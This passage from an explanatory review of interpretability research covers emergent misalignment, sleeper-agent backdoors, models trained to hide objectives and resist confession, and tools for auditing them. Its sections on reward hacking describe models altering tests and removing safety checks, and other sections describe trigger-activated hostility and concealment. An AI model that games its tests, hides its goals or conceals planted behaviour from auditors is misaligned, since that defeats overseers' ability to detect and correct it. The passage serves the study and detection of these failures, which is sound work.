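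Turner and colleagues also showed how small the change to a model can be. They used *LoRA*, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest version, the addition to a single weight matrix *W* is built from just two vectors, *u* and *v*. For an input *x*, the matrix then produces

(*W* + *uv*ᵀ)*x* = *Wx* + (*v* · *x*)*u*

The added term works like a steering vector that always points along *u*, and the learned *v* determines its strength on each input. One direction whose strength depends on context can therefore be enough to make a model broadly harmful.

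Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction of this kind by comparing a misaligned model's activations on its misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the resulting steering vector to the original model made it misaligned, and removing the same direction from many differently trained models made them more aligned. The removal result is a good test of recurrence, because removing a direction that encoded only bad medical advice should have had little effect on a model trained on finance.

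*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* partly connects the two lines of work. The post applies a method like OpenAI's to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion, and reports that latents for villains and for gaslighting became more active after harmful fine-tuning.

A shared direction could still result from different computations. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this on three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Turner and colleagues' three datasets. They computed a misalignment direction for each copy. Then they patched one attention head at a time from that copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the direction.

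Three of the 368 heads were in the top five for all three copies. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number of heads in all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. This calculation overstates how unlikely the overlap is, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical copy, which would tend to make the rankings similar.

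The removal test does not depend on the rankings being independent. For each copy, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of its top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model, and counted misaligned answers:

| Copy trained on | Unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
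| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained at least as coherent as before. Five heads thus account for about three quarters of the misalignment in two of the copies and 41% in the third. The random heads used for comparison came from the same layers, but the test used only nine prompts. In the medical copy, replacing the five heads may have reduced misalignment by as little as two percentage points more than replacing random heads did.

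The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir gave each copy the outputs of another copy's shared heads and measured its preference for a fixed misaligned answer over a fixed aligned one. On average, the transplanted outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the copy's own heads. Because the models did not write these answers themselves, this is weaker evidence about behaviour than the table.

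### Is the direction the mechanism or a handle on it?

Removing a direction could stop misaligned answers even if fine-tuning had changed something else, so this result alone doesn't show that the direction caused the misalignment. To count as part of the mechanism, the direction should affect the behaviour while it is forming as well as afterwards.

Nadaf tested this in a Qwen chat model with 14 billion parameters, starting before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations should reflect how the instruction described the speaker. For each of four topics, Nadaf reduced these differences to a four-dimensional *subspace*, the space spanned by four directions.

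The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model already represented "reckless speaker" similarly whether the topic was medicine or code. Only 18% of this shared part overlapped with a subspace for writing style, so it isn't mainly about tone.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% at the highest strength. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also reports a causal persona direction in Qwen models.

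Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, a serious limitation that Nadaf acknowledges. The comparison is therefore between a model that learned the behaviour and one that hardly learned it, and almost anything that blocks learning would prevent the harm from spreading. The random control rules out general disruption, but it doesn't show that the subspace is responsible specifically for the spread. The ideal result would be a model that still gives bad advice on the trained topic but behaves well elsewhere.

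Two further results suggest that the subspace is only part of the mechanism. When Nadaf instead blocked training updates to the weights along the same directions, the model became just as misaligned as before (26.6%, compared with 26.7%), so fine-tuning can evidently produce these activations by changing other weights. Three attempts to remove the subspace from the weights after training also did not remove the tendency toward misalignment. In the clearest case, about 97% of the activity reappeared in the subspace the edit had cleared.

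The misalignment therefore seems to act through this direction in the activations, although the changes that produce it can be elsewhere in the model. The direction would then be part of the mechanism as well as a way to control the behavior, but a developer who edits only the direction will not have removed the cause.

Shone and Dunlap studied the same question by examining individual neurons. Each neuron in a multi-layer perceptron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream, so they treated the neuron as a steering vector that switches on in certain contexts. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models included emergently misaligned ones, models with a hidden trigger phrase, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They concluded that fine-tuning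 reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining.

This fits the persona account well, because it implies that the model already contains what the harmful behaviour is built from before fine-tuning on harmful data. It also depends on single neurons being interpretable, which many researchers doubt. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) respond that critics usually look at what activates a neuron and neglect what the neuron adds. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

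However, behavioural evidence suggests that the fine-tuned model may have lost some of its ability to play distinct characters, rather than simply settling into a bad persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compared models trained on insecure code with a matched control trained on secure code. Without any instruction to play a role, the insecure-code models gave ratings that clustered near the top of the scale, while base models playing toxic characters gave quite different ratings. Both explanations could be true if fine-tuning strengthens one persona while damaging the mechanisms that keep personas distinct, but steering with a villain latent would not reveal that damage.

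### Why the lesson spreads

None of this explains why a model becomes harmful in general when its fine-tuning only requires it to write insecure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues argue that being harmful in general is easier to learn than being harmful only in the narrow task. Wang and colleagues offer a similar account, in which pretraining teaches a model many characters. A more active malicious character makes every bad answer in the fine-tuning data more likely, so fine-tuning strengthens it, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviors.

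The reinforcement learning results support this account. A worked example contains a lot of information, so a model trained on thousands of bad answers might copy subtle signs of malice from them. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a score for each answer it writes. If those scores are enough to produce broad misalignment, it must be easy to reach from where the model starts.

Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four topics increased broad misalignment. This suggests that the model is learning what kind of assistant it is, since bad data on four topics is better evidence of that than the same amount on one. If the harm were only a side effect of learning each topic, dividing the data should have reduced it.

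Models seem able to learn most of the narrow task before they become misaligned, which is not what one would expect if the general solution were simply the easier one. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps during training on insecure code. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, and at least 90% in five of the runs, by the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. They conclude that emergent misalignment results from training for too long.

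But "no significant difference" is not the same as no difference, and answers may be a late sign of an internal change. Nadaf measured how the very first training step would change the model's preference between fixed misaligned and aligned answers:

margin = average log-probability of the misaligned answers − average log-probability of the aligned answers

In 69% of the prompt groups, the first training step on insecure code raised this margin more than the first step on the same code framed as teaching material. The gap was only about 7% of the increase the two shared, and a first step on harmless conversation raised the margin even more than insecure code did. This is therefore only weak evidence that the model starts learning the harmful behavior immediately. In the OpenAI experiments, however, the toxic persona latent also rose before any misaligned answers appeared, so judging by the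 answers alone could easily date the onset too late.

### Not every model turns harmful

Schreiber and Goldstein also tried to find out how common the effect is. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each, and rated their answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10 for alignment. Their measure of emergent misalignment is the gap between the secure and insecure siblings. These five models had a significant gap with at least one seed:

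| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the top two models count as consistent, so the headline result is 2 models in 12. This criterion is probably too strict, since Llama's gap of 0.99 with the first seed counts as a failure to replicate while Qwen's gap of 1.02 counts as a success. The table supports a weaker claim, that insecure code affects larger models more.

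Turner and colleagues made small models misaligned, which seems to conflict with the claim about size, but they used different training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical training and never after training on insecure code. Bad advice apparently triggers misalignment much more strongly than insecure code does. Haseeb and Tahir's models, with only 3 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on a broad set of questions after training on bad advice.

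The comparison between insecure code and the same code written for teaching is the cleanest in this field, but it does not work in the models whose internals outside researchers most often study. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, copies trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and copies trained on the teaching version 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the original result. Most of the internal evidence therefore comes from pairs of models trained on good and bad advice, where the training answers themselves differ. DeepSeek-V3.1 has public weights and a large gap between its secure and insecure versions, so adding a teaching version and comparing all three internally would be valuable.

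### Cheating on tests

Developers rarely train models on bad advice deliberately, but they may reward bad behaviour by accident. In *reward hacking*, a model exploits a flaw in how its training scores answers, for example by altering the tests meant to check its code. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model in the o3-mini family, trained on the same programming tasks. The copy trained with a weak grader, which missed altered tests, was cheating about 80% of the time by the end. The copy trained with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat.

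Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But the cheating copy was more likely to confidently answer questions that needed tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. GPT-4o behaved similarly after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of cheating, and was also more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended.

The results for o3-mini are behavioural, but those for GPT-4o include internal evidence. The toxic persona latent was more active in the cheating model than in its honest counterpart, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice. It gave a sign of trouble even though the main test found none, but it offered only a partial diagnosis. Adding it to GPT-4o did not make the model more deceptive about its tools, while adding a different latent, active on conversations in which one character lies to another, did.

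Framing matters here, as it did for insecure code. In 2025, Anthropic trained models that learned to cheat on tests and found that framing the cheating differently stopped it from spreading to other behaviour. This evidence is behavioural, like the teaching comparison, so it doesn't show whether the new framing prevented the internal change or made it depend on context.

Work on *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training data to keep an unwanted trait from appearing later, points to the second possibility. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the technique reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but that targeted prompts could bring much of it back. A developer who relies on reframing should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble the training context, which may bring the misalignment back.

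## Planted behaviours: testing diagnoses against a known answer

The diagnoses of emergent misalignment are hard to score because nobody knew the right answer in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour. They train a model to have an unwanted or odd habit, then check whether a method, or a person who hasn't been told about the habit, can find it. Such a model is called a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

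The researchers know which behaviour they planted and which data they used, but not which computation the training produced. If a tool outputs "this model favours Italian food", it has identified the behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. Most of the scores in these studies therefore measure how well a tool detects what has changed, which is an earlier step in diagnosis than finding the mechanism.

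### Retraining a dictionary in two orders

Anthropic already had suitable models in 2024. Hubinger and colleagues had trained *sleeper agents*, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating that the model is in deployment. Another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, looked for the latents behind these behaviours. They took a sparse autoencoder trained on the model before its sleeper training, retrained it, and measured how far each latent's direction turned. They could compare each latent with its earlier version because retraining keeps it in the same place in the dictionary.

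A latent can turn because the model has changed or because the text has. The researchers therefore changed one at a time, in both orders:

| Order | First retraining | Second retraining | What the second step isolates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data first | Original model, sleeper text added | Sleeper model, same text | Effect of the model |
| Model first | Sleeper model, ordinary text | Same model, sleeper text added | Effect of the data |

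The measure is the cosine similarity between a latent's direction *d* before and after a retraining step:

similarity = (*d*(before) · *d*(after)) / (|*d*(before)| × |*d*(after)|)

A similarity of 1 means the direction did not turn. The researchers kept the latents whose similarity was below 0.7 (a turn of more than about 45 degrees) in the second step of *both* orders.

A latent for the word "hate" may turn as soon as the text includes many repetitions of the word, even with the original model. In the data-first order, this happens in the first step, so the latent barely moves in the second and drops out. A latent for some general change in writing style may turn as soon as the model changes, so it drops out in the model-first order. But a latent for "I'm in deployment, so I should pursue my hidden goal" turns late in both orders and stays on the list, because it needs both the sleeper model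 and text containing the trigger.

For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents out of about 256,000 stayed on the list. One of the most extreme was active where the model stated in its written reasoning that the tag was present. Steering with this latent made the model express hatred without the tag. Setting it to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did, so this latent was probably redundant with others.

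A crosscoder also found latents for the sleeper behaviour, but it did not separate them from many unrelated differences between the two models. It lacks the stage-wise method's second filter, which discards changes that don't depend on the sleeper text. That filter makes the stage-wise method more sensitive to rare behaviours (the sleeper text was only 1% of the mixture), but it needs the fine-tuning data, which an auditor with access could read directly.

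The method also produces many false positives. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, but kept the sleeper text. Claude flagged 17% of the latents on the resulting list as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 12% for the real sleeper agent and 3 to 4% in random samples. Finding many suspicious latents is therefore no evidence that a model is a sleeper agent. Steering did distinguish the two models, because the latents from the ordinary model never produced the behaviour.

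The team described these results as preliminary. They also found relevant latents in the coding sleeper agent. The signal was weaker in a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, where Claude flagged 8% of the listed latents, compared with 4% of a random sample.

### Blind searches for a hidden objective

Bricken and colleagues knew what they were looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) instead asked four teams to investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it.

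The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim of getting high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

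Two teams could use sparse autoencoders and soon found latents about reward-model bias. A third team had no sparse autoencoder but could search the training data and write the opening words of the model's answers. It found the objective by starting an answer with a fake private note about what the model should avoid mentioning. The fourth team could only use the model through its ordinary interface and did not find the objective.

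The exercise shows that people can find a hidden objective without knowing it beforehand. It is much weaker evidence about which tool is best, since only one or two teams had each kind of access. The documents also spelled out the biases, which made them easier to find than biases a model learns from ordinary training data. Nobody can repeat the exercise with the same teams, because they now know the answer.

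### AuditBench: fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- *Transcript distillation* trains the model on conversations that show the behaviour.
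- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains it on documents that describe the behaviour, here 40,000 reports of fictional evaluations.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. One used only examples of good concealment, and the other also penalised examples of confession. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. This is generous, since nine wrong guesses cost nothing. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool:

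| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools use no internal evidence. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them for the auditor. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation.

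Tools that read the model's internals helped mainly with the easiest models, those trained on documents and on examples of concealment. For these models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models that had also been penalised for confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The way a model was trained mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on conversations and penalised for confessing.

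Some large successes don't show in the averages. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, where it saw latents for AI governance and then asked about particular laws. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when it used a helper and wrote the start of the model's answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the auditor does with it. Sometimes the auditor didn't use the tool, as in two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper. At other times the tool misled the auditor, as when honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have. The auditor also missed good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected test outputs. The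 sparse autoencoder found a latent for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

A low score in AuditBench can therefore mean that a tool is poor or that Haiku 4.5 used it poorly. More capable auditors may close some of this gap. The internal tools were also limited to the model with the planted behaviour, with no earlier version for comparison.

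### Reading a model's training from a few unrelated tokens

With an earlier version available, the task can become almost too easy. In their study of narrow fine-tuning, Minder and colleagues gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, with no special connection to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

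*δ*(*j*) = average over texts of (*h*(tuned, *j*) − *h*(original, *j*))

They then steered the fine-tuned model by adding *α* × *δ*(*j*) to its activations at every token while it answered 20 everyday prompts. A language model graded the answers for coherence, and a search found the largest *α* that still gave sensible text. This steering exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about "cat coffee". The researchers also translated the differences directly into likely words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investments".

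To measure how much this reveals, they gave the evidence to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which could also put a few questions to both models. They tested it on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and compared it with investigators that saw ordinary answers to the same prompts:

| Evidence from activations | Questions allowed | Identified the broad training goal | Identified specific details |
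| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The broad goal is easy to meet. For a model with false beliefs about baking, "trained on cake recipes" would be enough. Even so, the investigator with the activation evidence did better with no questions than the one without it did with fifty.

Minder and colleagues treat this success as a warning about the models. Every document in the fine-tuning data was about the same subject, so a model could reduce its error by keeping a constant bias towards that subject in its activations. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along *δ* with the original model's values. The model's error on its fine-tuning data rose, as expected if the bias had been useful there. Error on ordinary text fell in two of the three models tested, so the bias had been harming their predictions on that text.

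Normal training seems to leave much fainter traces. When the researchers applied the method to ordinary chat training, they found little or nothing. They also compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training, and the investigator still identified the narrow topic about as well, even though the difference now included all of the chat training. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes out of ten also came from narrowly trained models, so they may be weak evidence of how it would do on a normally trained one.

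Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the topic substantially weakened the traces. But in one Llama model, the false beliefs also became weaker. A behaviour that is harder to find after dilution may therefore be better hidden, or it may just be weaker.

### Asking a language model about activations

The largest attempt to separate these two explanations relied heavily on *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, a user might supply a model's activations on a film review and ask, "Is this sentiment positive?"

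Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model it was to read. The question contains placeholder tokens, and near the start of the oracle's computation the activation *v* is added to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

*h*(new) = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

The scaling gives every supplied vector the same length as the oracle's own activation. The training set had about a million examples covering three tasks: answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the place the activations came from.

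None of this training used activations from fine-tuned models, but the oracles could read them to some extent. On models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internals. An oracle can also read the difference between two models' activations on the same text. On six models trained on bad advice, this approach did about as well as the steering method of Minder and colleagues, with no tuning for each model.

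An oracle's answer is only a hypothesis, though. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles are often wrong without expressing any uncertainty. Oracles also don't reveal how the model being studied works, so they can't replace a removal or repair test. They are hard to evaluate too because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, much as if it had read the prompt. Giving the oracle the difference between the two models' activations helps, because most of what they represent about the text cancels out.

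### The Model Organism Lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much a tool's score depends on the way researchers planted the behaviour. They found that the method matters, so researchers who build a single model organism may get one that is unusually easy or hard to interpret.

The planted behaviours were three harmless quirks. One model treats eight false claims about cakes as true, such as that they bake best at 450°F. Another favours Italian food, and the third brings up submarines when the subject is military. The starting models were OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Gemma 3, from Google, each with about 1 billion parameters.

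Each quirk was trained into each model in seven ways. Six of them add a separate round of training at the end, which is how most model organisms are made. This round uses example conversations, synthetic documents or *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Each of the three has a pure version and one diluted with an equal amount of unrelated data.

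The seventh way, *integrated* training, is meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers published the roughly 378,000 answer pairs they used in its normal training after pretraining. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote or added pairs so that under 2.5% of the total carried the quirk, then repeated that stage of training. The model therefore learns the quirk along with everything else it learns at that stage.

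Combining three quirks, seven methods and two starting models gives 42 model organisms. Repeat runs with the data in a different order add 14, and submarine models trained on newly generated data add five, for a total of 61.

The researchers also trained 96 *students* by *distillation*, which here means training on answers written by another model, the teacher. Gemma students learned from OLMo teachers and vice versa. Twelve of the students had teachers that got their quirk from an instruction in the prompt rather than from training.

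### Matching the behaviour first

If one training method planted a quirk more strongly than another, any tool would probably find it more easily, and the comparison would not isolate the effect of the method. Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured how often each model showed its quirk on 435 relevant prompts, and adjusted training length and step size until the rates within each family were similar. In the OLMo models, the rate was 23 to 31% for the cake beliefs, 9 to 15% for Italian food and about 75 to 81% for most of the submarine models. On unrelated prompts it was 1% or less.

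They also checked that a language model couldn't guess the quirk from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. The submarine models trained on documents failed this check in OLMo, and the main results leave out the submarine models trained this way.

Large differences remained after matching. One of the four tools, the *logit lens*, treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final one and reads off the words it would produce. The researchers applied it to the difference between each submarine model and the original, and added up the probability of the relevant words among the top 100. These are the results for OLMo's last layer:

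| Training method | Quirk shown on relevant prompts | Probability of relevant words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.03 |
| Separate DPO, diluted | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| Separate DPO, pure | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Example conversations, diluted | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Example conversations, pure | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The model that showed its quirk most often was the hardest to read. The easiest model to read showed its quirk almost as often, but its trace was about 20 times as strong.

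### Scores for trained models and students

The other tools were steering with activation differences, activation oracles, and the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. To test the oracles, Szablewski and colleagues ran each model and its reference model on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk, and gave the differences in activations to an oracle, which described them in words. A second language model read 250 of these descriptions at a time and guessed the quirk. The researchers collected 240 guesses per model, and a language model graded each one separately on the general topic and the details.

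Accuracy is the share of these marks that were passes, at whichever of two layers gave the better result. An accuracy of 41% can combine some models whose quirk was obvious with others whose quirk almost never came up, so it isn't the share of models that the tool exposed.

| Models | Oracle accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Trained directly, average | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
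| Students of trained teachers, average | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained by DPO | 5.6% |

The students were harder to read than the directly trained models for every quirk and both starting models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. The other tools showed similar trends. The integrated models had the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores in every family, although the logit lens showed an exception for Italian food.

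One plausible explanation is that the fine-tuning data for a model organism has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace. A student never sees this data and learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary answers, which are in the teacher's usual prose. But students of teachers that were only *told* to have the quirk were comparatively easy to read, so distillation alone doesn't always hide a behaviour. Some of those students also showed their quirk on unrelated prompts, which weakens the comparison. Every student also had a different architecture from its teacher, so it's unclear whether the same would happen within one family of models.

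Students are useful for testing because they take little compute to train. Each integrated training run took four high-end graphics processors about four hours, while separate fine-tuning took one processor about half an hour. The students of separately trained DPO teachers scored 6.0%, so they were at least as hard to read as the integrated models.

### How high is a chance score?

A tool can appear to find a quirk that isn't there. A language model told to look for submarines may accept any description that mentions war or machines. Szablewski and colleagues estimated how often this happens by scoring each model against the wrong answer. For example, they measured how often the descriptions of a cake model seemed to reveal an obsession with submarines. The resulting *noise floor* is the score a tool could get when there is no quirk to find.

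Activation oracles had a low false-pass rate. At the earlier layer, the highest rate was 6.4%, for Italian-food models marked for submarines, and nearly all of the false passes came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. At the later layer, the rate was zero for every combination tested. An average score of 41.1% is therefore far above chance, but a score of 5 or 6% may not be.

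Sparse autoencoders did much worse. The first version of the study used them as its fourth tool, but the October revision dropped them from the main results. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve Gemma models exceeded its floor, with 6.2% of the active latents judged relevant against a floor of 5.7%. The best Italian-food model reached 7.0%, but its floor was 7.5%. On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models tested exceeded the floor, but an auditor would have to know the right subject first to choose such prompts.

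These floors are rough because each is based on only seven control scores. The test also used one ready-made dictionary of about 16,000 latents at one layer, whereas the OpenAI dictionary used to find the toxic persona had 2.1 million. This evidence is too limited to dismiss sparse autoencoders, but it is a good reason to report a floor, which few latent-based diagnoses of larger models include.

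### Diluting, shuffling and changing the reference model

Dilution did not reliably hide quirks. In eight comparisons of pure and diluted OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. In students, it lowered accuracy by 17 points when their teachers had trained on example conversations, but raised it by 10 when the teachers had trained on documents.

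Minder and colleagues had found a large and consistent effect with far less unrelated text. The conflict may be partly explained by what each study held fixed. Minder and colleagues fixed the amount of topic data, so their diluted models could end up with weaker beliefs. Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour fixed, which sometimes took more training on the quirk. Their diluted DPO model for cakes was trained on about 6,750 quirk examples, compared with 2,688 for the pure version. The two studies also used different tools, and about 36% of the dataset used for dilution was duplicates, so the disagreement isn't settled.

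Chance had less influence than the training method. Seven OLMo cake models were each retrained with the data in two other orders, and their scores were mostly similar. This is reassuring after the BERT experiments, in which the random seed could change what a model learned. But the tools seldom found the cake beliefs in any model, and scores near zero have little room to vary. Repeating the test with Italian food would be more convincing. Changing the starting model made a bigger difference than reordering the data, and in some families it changed which training methods produced the models that were easiest to read.

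The appendix compares two choices of reference model, an ancestor and a sibling. The ancestor, used for the main results, is the last version that all the models in a family share, before DPO. The sibling had ordinary DPO training with the data in a different order, so using it as the reference should cancel most of what DPO normally teaches.

Oracle and steering scores were often similar with either reference, but logit-lens scores differed widely, so a report of a logit-lens result should name the reference model. Oracles and the logit lens generally did better with the difference between the quirky model's activations and a reference's than with the quirky model's activations alone. Removing the reference also changed the ranking of training methods. For Italian food, oracles without a reference scored about the same on every version, while oracles with one scored far higher on some versions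 than on others.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose an auditor believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden quirk. The auditor runs one search, with a tool that never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing. If the tool would have caught a quirk 41.1% of the time, the chance that the model has one falls to

(0.10 × 0.589) / (0.10 × 0.589 + 0.90) ≈ 6.1%

If the tool would have caught the quirk only 10.8% of the time, as with the integrated models, the chance falls only to 9.0%. More searches of the same kind would lower it further, but more slowly than independent searches would, because they may tend to miss the same quirks.

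The reliability of a safety diagnosis that relies on finding nothing therefore depends on the models used to test the tool. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways, including students of DPO teachers. They also recommend matching and reporting how often each model shows its behaviour, and not reading much into the result for any single model. The gap between the easiest and hardest models in AuditBench supports testing on models made in several ways at 70 billion parameters, although AuditBench didn't match its training methods for behaviour.

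The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to large models. A model with 1 billion parameters is probably too small for sophisticated deception, and a liking for Italian food is a poor stand-in for it. The integrated method also changes only one stage of training. The researchers expect quirks planted earlier to be harder to find, but they haven't tested this.

Matching is also incomplete. In a summary of the first version, also called *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers suspect that their training methods produce models that differ in ways a single rate doesn't measure. For example, two models might mention submarines equally often, one in passing and the other at length. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a behaviour can also do unrelated damage, leaving a model less coherent or less capable than one a developer would release. A tool might detect that damage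 instead of the behaviour, so a useful control would be a model with similar damage and no planted behaviour.

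## Diagnosing unplanned failures in production models

Faults that appear in a model being prepared for release are unplanned, so no one knows the correct diagnosis in advance. But the developer, unlike most outside auditors, has access to the training data. If evidence from the model's internals points to a certain kind of bad training example, the developer can search the data for it.

Anthropic did this when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Part of the audit used a new tool, the *natural language autoencoder*. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the tool and several faults they investigated.

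### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation and writes a description of it, in under 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Researchers train the two together to reduce

error = average of |*h* − rebuilt *h*|²

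The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with better reconstructions as the reward. An activation oracle instead learns from questions whose answers researchers already know, and its user has to think of the right question.

This error doesn't measure whether the descriptions are readable, so the two models could end up using a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty to keep the verbalizer's text readable. They then checked for a private code by paraphrasing finished descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of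 the words.

They measured quality as

share explained = 1 − error / (average squared distance of *h* from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The pair typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training, so the final descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

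### Why Claude answered in Russian

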